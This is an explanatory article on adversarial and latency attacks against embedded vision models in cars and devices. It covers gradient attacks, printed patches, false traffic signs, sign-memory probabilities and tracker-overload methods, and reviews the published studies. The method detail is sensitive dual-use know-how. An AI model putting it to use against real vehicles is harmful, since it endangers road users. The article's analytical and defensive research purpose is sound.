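# Adversarial and availability attacks on machine learning in safety-critical embedded systems

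## Embedded machine learning and the attacks it faces

Embedded machine learning is the use of trained models, mostly neural networks, on small computers inside products, such as the camera unit of a car, the flight computer of a drone, a doorbell or a heart monitor. IEEE's *Embedded system* defines an embedded system as a computer built into a larger device to do one predetermined job. The manufacturer, not the user, programs it, either at the factory or later through controlled upgrades. The manufacturer also chooses the hardware to suit the job, so memory, electrical power and computing time are limited.

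*Towards secure private and trustworthy human-centric embedded machine learning* (Butt, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers commonly train a network in a data centre, compress it to a size measured in kilobytes and load it onto a microcontroller, a cheap processor that draws very little power. Running the network on the device avoids sending images to a server and keeps them private. The result can also go straight to a machine that acts on it.

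An attacker can target that result with an integrity attack, which makes it wrong, or an availability attack, which makes it late, resource-intensive to compute, or absent. Both terms follow the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Whether either attack is feasible depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker can access, what they know and want, and what resources they have. For example, someone who can only print images poses a different threat from someone who can solder connections to the device's circuit board.

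### One frame, from sensor to brake

In a camera that looks for pedestrians and can apply a vehicle's brakes, the sensor turns light into a grid of numbers, and a transfer circuit copies the grid into memory. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) worked with this arrangement of sensor, transfer circuit and memory on three commercial microcontroller boards. Each board had an image sensor that delivers at most 30 frames per second, or one every 33 milliseconds.

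Next, a short preprocessing program crops the frame, shrinks it and rescales the brightness values to the format the network takes. The network passes the result through layers of multiplications and additions and outputs a list of candidate boxes, each with a score for "pedestrian". Post-processing discards low-scoring candidates, merges overlapping boxes (usually by non-maximum suppression) and often links the remaining boxes to those from earlier frames to form a track with the pedestrian's position and speed. The controller, normally a conventional program with no machine learning, compares that track with the vehicle's own motion and computes a braking command. The actuator, a motor or valve, carries out the command.

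The smallest devices lack most of this. Their only output may be one pin on the chip whose voltage rises when the network detects a person.

An attack can enter the chain at different points, and its effect must persist through every later stage. A printed pattern enters through the camera and passes through all the stages, whereas an attacker with physical possession of the device can bypass the sensor and feed data directly into the stages after it. An error in the network does not necessarily cause a braking error. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects the same pedestrian in the next, the track may continue undisturbed. Publications on attacks mostly report success rates per frame, which therefore do not measure how often an attack would cause an accident.

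### The gradient attack

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the search for one as an optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the right answer, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, the measure of error that engineers make small during training. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

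$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The condition under the maximum is the budget, which in this common version means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Training uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, to adjust the weights and lower the loss. The attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to adjust the picture and raise the loss.

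The simplest attack of this kind takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed computing the gradient with respect to the input, keeping only its signs, and moving every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For example, a toy detector takes three inputs between 0 and 1 and computes the score $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$, where a positive score means "pedestrian". The frame contains a pedestrian, so the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. For the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), the score is 0.5, so the detector is right, and the loss is 0.474. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (−0.755, 1.133, −0.378). With a budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second to increase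 the loss.

| Input | Weight | Value before | Change | Value after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| $x_2$ | −3 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Score | | | | | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The score is now negative, so the classifier no longer reports a pedestrian, and the loss has risen to 0.744. The score fell by 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1). No other change within the budget lowers the score further, so the one-step attack is exact for a linear classifier. Of the eight ways to move each of the three inputs up or down by 0.1, only this one changes the classifier's answer, which is why random noise of the same size does much less harm.

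Three inputs needed a change of a tenth of the full range. Images need far less because small changes add up across their many inputs. A greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels has 9,216 inputs. If the weights average 0.017 in size, a change of one grey level out of 255 in every pixel moves the score by 0.6. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this accumulation the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested the attack on a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to a person, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

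A deep network is nonlinear, so its gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it. The stronger attack that Mądry and colleagues studied takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and brings the picture back within the allowed amount of change whenever it goes over.

### Printed patterns

All of this assumes that the attacker can set pixel values directly. When the pattern is printed on a sticker or a T-shirt, the printer gets the colours slightly wrong, distance makes the pattern look smaller, a slanted view squeezes it, and sun and shadow change its brightness. An image tuned for one exact set of pixels usually stops working under these changes.

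Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, met the difficulty by changing the objective. They drew random viewpoints, distances, lighting conditions and printing errors, and looked for the surface pattern that did best on average over all of them:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

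Here $t$ is one random transformation from the set $T$, $y_t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and the second term penalises visible change. They then 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern and photographed it 100 times from many angles. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. The attack was less successful on a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, which was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs, given another wrong label in 31, and labelled correctly in 10.

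Later measurements found printed patches less reliable. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached them to seven objects, three of them road signs, and took about 305 pictures of each scene. The patches worked in 45% of all views. They worked in 63% of views from closer than one metre and nearly head-on, but in only 0.2% at the same distance and more than 45 degrees off to the side. Beyond three metres, the figure was between 20% and 25%. The decline was not smooth, since similarly steep views from one to three metres gave 67%, the highest value of all, so individual figures deserve little weight. The comparison with the digital shortcut is more informative, because pasting a warped copy of the patch into the picture by computer predicted 60% success in the close, steep views where the real print almost never worked.

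Digital tests can even misidentify the strongest attack. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), the patch variant that disturbed a vehicle's surroundings was the strongest in digital tests, but the variant on the vehicle itself was generally stronger once printed.

Some patches do work in physical tests. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle for a patch worn by a person, with strong results at 1 to 1.5 metres and acceptable ones up to 30 degrees to either side. People stand that close to a doorbell camera, but a car at 50 km/h covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second and needs some 14 metres to brake to a halt on a dry road, so a patch that works only at that range takes effect too late to matter. *Robust Physical Adversarial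 Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests in this field for often presenting isolated successes without measuring a patch's limits. A success rate reported without distances or angles is of very little use for judging risk.

### What the attacker knows

The gradient attack needs the model's weights. An attack with access to the weights is called a white-box attack, and one without is called a black-box attack. A black-box attack is the realistic case for a stranger on the street, and it is still feasible. The attacker can query the model with many images and use its outputs to build adversarial examples, or can train a substitute model for the same task, compute adversarial examples on it, and use them against the original model. The second method relies on transfer, which means that an adversarial example built on one model also works on another. One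 explanation for transfer, according to NIST's taxonomy, is that different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes.

Quantization of embedded models at first looked like a defence. It means storing and computing a network in low-precision numbers, typically 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, so that it fits a small device. The network's output then changes in steps rather than smoothly. The gradient is zero on each step and undefined at its edge, so an attacker who follows gradients gets no direction. In figures that Huckelberry and colleagues compile from earlier work, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's confidence scores cut a full-precision image classifier's accuracy by 64 percentage points but did not reduce the 8-bit version's accuracy.

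To avoid searching for adversarial examples directly on the quantized model, Huckelberry and colleagues trained a full-precision substitute on its outputs, attacked the substitute, and used the resulting examples against the quantized model. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0% on a standard set of small photographs, but by only 10 to 13 points on a person-detection task. The full-precision photograph classifier dropped by nearly as much as the quantized one, from 84.8% to 40.2%, which suggests that quantization had mostly blocked the search for adversarial examples rather than removed them. Huckelberry and colleagues still present the weakness as specific to quantized hardware, in the sense that competing attacks do better than theirs on full-precision models.

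Quantization gives some protection against patch attacks, but they still often succeed. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), going from 32 to 8 bits reduced the success rates of two patch attacks on one image model from 92% to 62% and from 85% to 60%. Butt and colleagues found that using coarser input values also partly weakened attacks, but slightly reduced accuracy on normal inputs. Quantization makes attacks harder, but does not give enough assurance to support a safety claim.

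### Being late

A correct result can also fail by arriving after its deadline, the time by which it must arrive to be of use. The worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on given hardware. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, reserve "worst case" for a maximum that has been proved or exhaustively checked. The slowest run in a non-exhaustive test does not qualify, because a slower run may exist and an attacker will look for it.

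A slowed computation misses its deadline only if the added delay exceeds its slack, the time between its normal completion and the deadline. Suppose the braking camera has 33 milliseconds per frame and its stages take 27 in total, including 2 for post-processing. The slack is 6 milliseconds. An attacker who triples the post-processing time adds 4 milliseconds, and the frame still meets its deadline. An attacker who multiplies it by six adds 10, and the result is 4 milliseconds late. Gu and colleagues make the general point that the factor by which an attack slows a model does not alone determine whether the surrounding system fails. Failure also depends on the slowed stage's share of the total time, whether delays accumulate from frame to frame, and the fallback, which is the simpler behaviour a system adopts when its main function is late or doubtful.

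Latency attacks increase the computation needed to process an input. A sponge example is an input built to raise a network's energy use or running time. Both can leave the network's output correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may miss them.

### Why delegation raises the stakes

A wrong label on a holiday photograph does little harm. There are several reasons to think the same mistake matters more when a device acts on it, some stronger than others.

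When a model makes fast decisions, no person can correct its output in time. At 30 frames per second, a driver who needs a second to react is 30 frames behind. Slower decisions leave time for correction. A parking operator can review a disputed number plate weeks later, and a driver watching the road can still stop at a sign that the car has missed. People at the scene also make the attacker's task harder. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) considers a face-recognition checkpoint with a guard beside it and concludes that the attacker's best option is a disguise that fools both the guard and the system.

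Access is a stronger reason. The scene in front of a road camera is public, and the device itself is often within reach. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of attacker: those who can only choose inputs and watch outputs, those who control the device's software, those who physically hold a unit (device capture), and those with a laboratory that can open the chip. Even temporary possession is useful to an attacker. Huckelberry and colleagues put the contact time for the 50,000 queries behind their substitute model at between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the board. A cloud service also answers strangers' queries, but its operator can count them and close the account; a doorbell on somebody's workbench offers no such control. This reason is weaker for equipment behind locked doors, such as an aircraft's computer, because few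 strangers could spend three hours alone with it.

Embedded devices also have fixed computing capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs correctly. A data centre operator can add machines to provide it, but a device such as a doorbell is limited to its built-in chip. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 publications from 2019 to 2025. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but they found no defence papers on them. Defences exist for larger machines, though it is unclear whether they would fit on small devices. An overloaded device also has no spare server to call on, but the simplicity of small systems makes them harder to overload. A plain network on ordinary hardware performs the same multiplications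 for every picture, so an attacker can slow down little except the stages whose work depends on the content, such as the merging of detection boxes.

Many units share one model, so an adversarial example that works on one will often work on the rest. Oesch and colleagues conclude that a single extraction can expose a whole fleet. In 2021 intruders gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras of the security company Verkada, cameras that ran their own image analysis. They used poor passwords and network controls rather than an adversarial example, but the breach indicates how many devices a shared weakness can affect. Huckelberry and colleagues refer to "millions of devices" but give no count. Sharing a model does not by itself distinguish embedded systems from cloud services, which also serve everyone from one model.

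Cloud and embedded models differ in how fast their owners can replace them. A cloud operator swaps a model once for all users, but firmware updates are difficult or impossible for many embedded systems, according to Huckelberry and colleagues. In cars and aircraft, the formal development rules listed in IEEE's entry also slow any change, because engineers must trace every requirement through the code to a test result. A sticker that works on such a fleet may therefore keep working for years. The shared model and the slow updates make a serious argument only when combined. Even a fast update needs a remedy to deliver, and stronger attacks have defeated many of the defences published so far, according to NIST's taxonomy.

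### Simpler ways to defeat a stop sign

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* raises a good objection to much of this work. It questions why an attacker would subtly alter a stop sign, the field's favourite example, when they could put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. These simpler attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle, unlike the printed patches above. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. The paper also looked for a real product that an attacker would have to fool with an imperceptible change and found no compelling case.

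Real attackers have also used simple methods. NIST's taxonomy describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than run an optimisation. In a fraud case from 2022, US prosecutors said a man had got past a face-recognition service with wigs.

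The objection does not cover every case. Drivers and road crews notice a fallen sign, and the crews put it back, but a pattern that people overlook can stay in place. The 2018 paper concedes that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. Some attackers also want the effect to travel with them. In an example from Huckelberry and colleagues, a motorist puts a sticker on a number plate to hide the car from a parking-fee camera. Finally, removing an object can make an output wrong but is unlikely to make it late, because the computer has less to process.

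At least for integrity attacks on road signs, the objection means that the vehicle, rather than the network, must be shown to be safe. A car that behaves safely when a sign is missing is also protected against most of what an adversarial sticker could do by hiding one. That protection doesn't extend to a sticker that makes one sign read as another, because the car then has a confident reading and nothing appears to be missing. This is a reason to test commercial sign readers as sold, as well as the bare networks that most laboratories attack.

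## Traffic-sign readers in production cars

A traffic-sign reader finds and identifies road signs in images from a car's front camera. It normally shows the result, such as the current speed limit, on the dashboard, and the driver decides how to respond. In some cars, the cruise control also adopts the limit. Outsiders generally cannot inspect the readers' neural networks, so most attackers have to work without the weights.

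A hiding attack makes the sign reader miss a real sign, a false-sign attack makes it report a sign that isn't there, and a misreading attack makes it mistake one sign for another. Several commercial readers keep a detected sign in memory, so the same success rate per frame can have very different effects for hiding and false-sign attacks.

### From research models to a commercial car

In the best-known attack on a road sign, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put stickers designed to look like graffiti or ordinary wear on stop signs. Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (2017) reported that their demonstration network consistently classified one altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The network was the researchers' own, not one from a production car. They published the method, known as RP2, at a conference in 2018, and later studies often use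 it for comparison.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the automotive supplier Harman moved the test to a commercial car. They could see only the final output of the car's sign reader, so they built adversarial speed-limit signs against their own classifiers and relied on them also fooling the car. They at first expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, they screened about 1,500 candidates against a second classifier and printed a small selection.

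Morgulis and colleagues then drove the car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h. The car's sign reader misread around 40% of the printed signs, and it misread those on almost every lap. The 40% applies only to signs that had survived the screening, so it is not the success rate for adversarial signs in general. They also counted a missing reading as a failed attack, although somebody who wants to hide a sign would count it as a success.

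Some signs used in an attempted integrity attack froze the sign reader for about a minute, which was an availability failure. Morgulis and colleagues had not expected this and could not find the cause from outside the system.

In a test published in 2020, technicians at the security company McAfee put a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 mph (*Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test*, Claims Journal, 2020). The car's cruise control accelerated until the researcher at the wheel slowed it down. McAfee did not consider this a serious risk to motorists. An industry reply in Fortune (2020) was that autonomous vehicles will supplement cameras with other data, such as crowd-sourced maps.

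### Four cars and thirty combinations

A successful attack on one car is weak evidence that others are vulnerable. Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested four car models from leading brands on the US market in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at a security conference in early 2025.

The researchers tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs using RP2 and two later published methods. They computed the attack patterns on two public detection networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, so the attacks could work on the cars only if the patterns transferred to the cars' own sign readers. They tested each combination of car, sign and attack in three runs at 5 mph, outdoors on sunny afternoons.

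Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The original papers on these attacks reported an average success rate of 51.6% on research models. Thirty is a small sample, and the combinations are not independent because many share a car or an attack. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 2% to 21%, still far below 51.6%.

Some attacks worked every time, however, so the owner of a vulnerable model faces a much higher risk than the average suggests. Three runs are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. An attack that works 37% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all three. A few of the 28 failures may also be attacks that work sometimes, since even a 63% success rate leaves about a 5% chance of three straight failures.

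An attacker with access to the same car model can also do better than the average success rate by trying several patterns in private and using only one that works.

UC Irvine (2025) overstated the study's results in its announcement, which described stickers that "can confuse self-driving vehicles, causing unpredictable and possibly hazardous operations". Most of the attacks failed, and the researchers tested whether commercial sign readers recognised a sign, not how a self-driving car would behave. The announcement also mentions cars seeing nonexistent signs, but on the cars themselves the researchers tested only attacks that hide real signs.

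### Sign memory

One likely reason for the low success rate is that the readers in three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. The researchers who found this design call it spatial memorization, because the car's position, rather than a set time, determines when the sign is cleared from memory.

The system keeps a detected sign in memory because a roadside sign leaves the camera's view shortly before the car reaches it, and a car that has to stop at the line still needs that information for the last few metres. The memory is also useful when something briefly blocks the view, such as a lorry.

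It changes the attacker's task as well. Suppose the camera has $n$ separate moments at which it could detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each moment with probability $p$, independently of the others. A single detection is enough to put the sign in memory. To hide a real sign, the attacker must therefore succeed at every moment:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n$$

For a false sign, the attacker needs only one success. The attack fails only if it fails at every moment, which has probability $(1-p)^n$, so:

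$$P_{\text{false}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If an approach has 20 independent moments, a hiding patch that works at 90% of moments hides the sign throughout with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A false sign that works at 10% of moments is read at least once with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

| Success per moment | Hiding, 5 moments | Hiding, 20 moments | False sign, 5 moments | False sign, 20 moments |
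|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 0.001% | under 0.001% | 41.0% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 3.1% | under 0.001% | 96.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a sign reader has 20 independent chances to read a sign, a patch meant to hide that sign needs a 96.6% chance of working each time to have an even chance of working all 20 times. A false sign has to be read only once, so a 3.4% chance each time gives it the same odds.

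An attack's success rate changes as the car approaches, so a more general version gives each moment $i$ its own rate $p_i$:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* uses two metrics to measure an attack's success against the whole sign reader. SysHA covers hiding attacks, and SysAA covers "appearing attacks", the researchers' term for false signs. Both metrics start from success rates measured on the model and take the reader's memory into account. When the researchers re-evaluated published attacks with these metrics, some of their findings contradicted claims in the original papers.

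### Where independence fails

Successive frames show nearly the same sticker, in the same light and from nearly the same angle, so a network that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If all 20 moments were perfectly correlated, they would count as one, and both formulas would reduce to $p$. The hiding patch in the example would then succeed 90% of the time instead of 12%, and the false sign 10% of the time instead of 88%. The success rates in a real approach probably fall between these extremes.

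Whatever the correlation between success at different moments, a hiding attack's overall chance of success is at most its chance at the least favourable moment, and a false sign's is at least its chance at the most favourable moment. A hiding patch that works only 10% of the time at close range therefore has at most a 10% chance overall, however well it works from further away.

The results from the four cars also fit poorly with the assumption that each moment is fully independent. A hiding attack with a 51.6% chance of success at each moment, the average in the earlier papers, would succeed at all 20 independent moments about twice in a million attempts. That average mixes strong and weak attacks, so the comparison is rough. Still, a hiding attack that works in every run needs a success rate close to 100% throughout the approach, strongly correlated frames, or a reader without sign memory.

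The low test speed also gave the readers about six times as many chances to detect each sign as they would get at 30 mph. Over the last 30 metres before a sign, a camera that takes 30 frames per second captures about 400 frames at 5 mph but only 67 at 30 mph. The extra frames make hiding a sign harder, so 6.67% may be too low for normal traffic, although motion blur at higher speeds could weaken the printed pattern.

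The formulas also assume that the sign reader accepts a sign after a single detection. If it required at least three detections in the 20 moments, the 10% false sign would succeed 32% of the time instead of 88%, and the 90% hiding patch would succeed 68% of the time instead of 12%. A manufacturer that requires more detections therefore makes false signs less likely to succeed, but also makes real signs easier to hide.

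When an attacker has to cause a misreading depends on which reading the system keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to succeed early, while the sign is still small in the image. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to succeed at the end, when the sign is clearest in the image. It is unclear which rule commercial sign readers follow.

### Fooling the network without changing the driving

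Much the same team had already found that an attack can fool a network without changing what the vehicle does. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published hiding attacks would make an automated car run a stop sign. They filmed printed signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detection networks still detected the signs. They then fed these detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller.

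The simulated car never ran the stop sign with any of the five pairings of attack and network, in ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph. Yet the most effective attack, RP2 against the older network YOLO v2, had a success rate of 71.2% when tested against the model alone.

The measurements by distance explain much of this contrast:

| Distance to the sign | Clean sign detected | Sign with RP2 stickers detected |
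|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is the network's average miss rate for the altered sign across all nine distance bands. Its average miss rate for the clean sign was 66.4%, because it could not detect any stop sign from beyond 20 metres. The stickers added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the network detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

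At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. In another pairing, YOLO v3 still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 metres from the sign, so the tracker was already following it before the car needed to brake. A patch that hides the sign only after that point does not affect the stop.

The zero violations do not prove safety, because the simulation probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. It dropped detections independently in each frame, at the rate measured for each distance. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for how large the sign looks along the approach and how the car brakes, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

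*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), one of the more recent papers to discuss this gap, cites it as a central reason for testing on physical hardware in a closed loop, where the vehicle's response changes what its camera captures next.

### False signs on production cars

If sign memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake, production cars should be more vulnerable to false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a false-sign attack on cars from two leading brands. The attack uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that detection networks classify as road signs. The researchers had no access to the cars' networks and relied on transfer from a public model.

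The researchers drove each car past a picture ten times per scenario, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its sign memory was clear, so that a sign left over from one run could not count as a success in the next. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs.

The result fits the formulas, but the contrast between 97% and 6.67% is not a controlled comparison. The two studies used different attacks and different signs, and nothing indicates that they tested the same cars. The new pictures may also transfer better than the older patterns. Testing hiding patches and false signs on the same cars would separate the effect of memory from the quality of the attack.

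Most drivers would not see a sign to obey in these pictures, but many might notice something odd. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, and only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life.

Ma and colleagues recorded only what the production cars displayed. To study the effect on driving, they used a simulator, where their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of older attacks never made it stop. In a separate comparison, a detector recognised their picture from as far as 30 metres, but recognised one of the older patterns only from about 15 metres. The car must detect a false sign early enough to respond, so a single late detection may appear on the dashboard without affecting the driving.

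Production cars have acted on false images in other experiments. *Phantom Menace*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how researchers at Ben-Gurion University projected a speed-limit sign onto a tree, a person onto a street, and false lane markings onto a road. A Tesla on Autopilot and a Renault with Mobileye's driver assistance swerved, stopped or slowed in response. The researchers used recognisable pictures of ordinary things and needed no adversarial pattern, which supports the objection that simple deception is often enough.

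### Better attackers and cars that obey signs

The four-car study does not show how well an attacker with the network's weights would do. A hiding attack on a commercial car can fail because the pattern does not transfer to the car's network, or because the car remembers a sign after detecting it once. The 6.67% success rate reflects both causes. Access to the weights would remove the transfer problem and let the attacker improve the pattern at the distances where it is weakest, but the pattern would still have to work throughout the approach. The success rate would probably rise, by an unknown amount. For false signs, the 97% success rate suggests that an attacker may not need the weights.

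Attack research from 2026 has mostly targeted research models. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) altered signs with infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras can detect. They filmed the signs from a moving car and ran the images through networks they trained themselves. Their hiding attack worked in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and in 85.7% at 30 km/h. If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once, a per-frame success rate of 85.7% would give the attack less than a 5% chance of hiding the sign over 20 independent moments, but an 85.7% chance if the frames were perfectly correlated. The per-frame success rate alone is not enough to determine where a real car would fall in that range. Zimmer and colleagues informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla of their findings but did not report a test on a production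 sign reader.

Another infrared attack on research models, in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), works only on cameras that are sensitive to infrared. The test by Ma and colleagues, from November 2025, seems to be the latest published test of production sign readers. Like the four-car tests, it took place on a sunny afternoon, so neither study covers attacks designed for the dark. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes patches that reflect light back towards its source and cause misreadings at night.

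Misreading a sign is more dangerous in a self-driving car because no driver can overrule the reading before the car acts on it, but the car may have a map to check the reading against. A map that lists a stop sign gives good protection against an attack that hides the sign. It gives less protection against a false temporary speed limit, because maps often omit real ones too. Zimmer and colleagues add that maps are often missing or out of date for new roads and construction zones. They also expect a car to brake if it sees a 20 km/h sign where its map gives 80 km/h, which seems plausible, but they did not test it.

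Defences for the network itself have improved but remain incomplete. PatchCleanser, an earlier method, masks parts of a picture and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same. If it does, the method can prove that no patch up to a given size could have changed the answer. On traffic signs, a mask can hide the digit that distinguishes one speed limit from another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original method could prove the correct answer for only 1.7% to 4.8% of test pictures. Training the classifier on masked pictures raised this to between 53.5% and 60.0%, which still leaves at least 40% of the pictures without a proof. The proof also does not cover a false sign, where the attacker supplies the whole object.

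*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested networks trained with a different method on a real 35 mph sign with printed patches. Standard networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and those trained with the new method did so in 12 of 16. The 16 cases came from four networks and only four photographs, all taken from less than five metres away, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in about a third of a second. The paper did not test attackers who have the networks' weights and adapt to the defence, which it leaves for future work.

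Filters that look for suspicious patterns can also stop the detector from finding genuine signs. Ma and colleagues tried three against their false signs. The strongest cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. With the mildest, the detector found 97% of genuine signs, but 83% of the attacks still succeeded.

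## Overloading the object tracker in a vehicle computer

An object tracker keeps a pedestrian or vehicle in memory for a short time after the detector loses it, much as a sign reader does with signs. An attacker can fill that memory with false objects, so the tracker has more to compare in every frame and finishes late. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) describes related attacks that drain a device's energy, but in a moving car the main danger is delay.

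### From candidate boxes to tracks

A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one pedestrian, because neighbouring positions in the image respond to the same figure. Each box has a position, a size, a class and a confidence score. Non-maximum suppression ("suppression" from here on) removes the duplicates. Muller, Song and colleagues, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, cite a survey in which 11 of 12 detection models relied on it. The usual procedure has four steps:

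1. Discard every box whose score is below a threshold.
2. Sort the remaining boxes by score and, if there are too many, keep a fixed number of the highest.
3. Keep the highest-scoring box and compare it with every other box of the same class.
4. Discard each box that overlaps it too much, then repeat step 3 with the best box left.

The overlap between two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67, and with a typical threshold of 0.5 the detector removes the box with the lower confidence score. If the offset is 50 pixels, the overlap is 0.33 and the detector keeps both.

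In an ordinary picture, the first few rounds of suppression remove most of the boxes. If no boxes overlap, suppression removes none, and $n$ boxes need $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. An attacker who wants to slow suppression therefore needs many small false boxes that do not overlap.

The tracker receives the $N$ surviving boxes and holds $M$ tracks from earlier frames. It predicts each track's current position, usually with a Kalman filter, which estimates position and speed from noisy measurements. It then scores how well every track fits every box and chooses the best overall pairing. The tracker starts a new track for each unmatched box, marks unmatched tracks as lost, and deletes any track that stays unmatched for $R$ frames.

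| Step | How the work grows |
|---|---|
| Suppression, when no boxes overlap | $n(n-1)/2$ |
| Predicting the tracks | $M$ |
| Comparing tracks with boxes | $M \times N$ |
| Choosing the best pairing | at most roughly $\max(M,N)^3$ |

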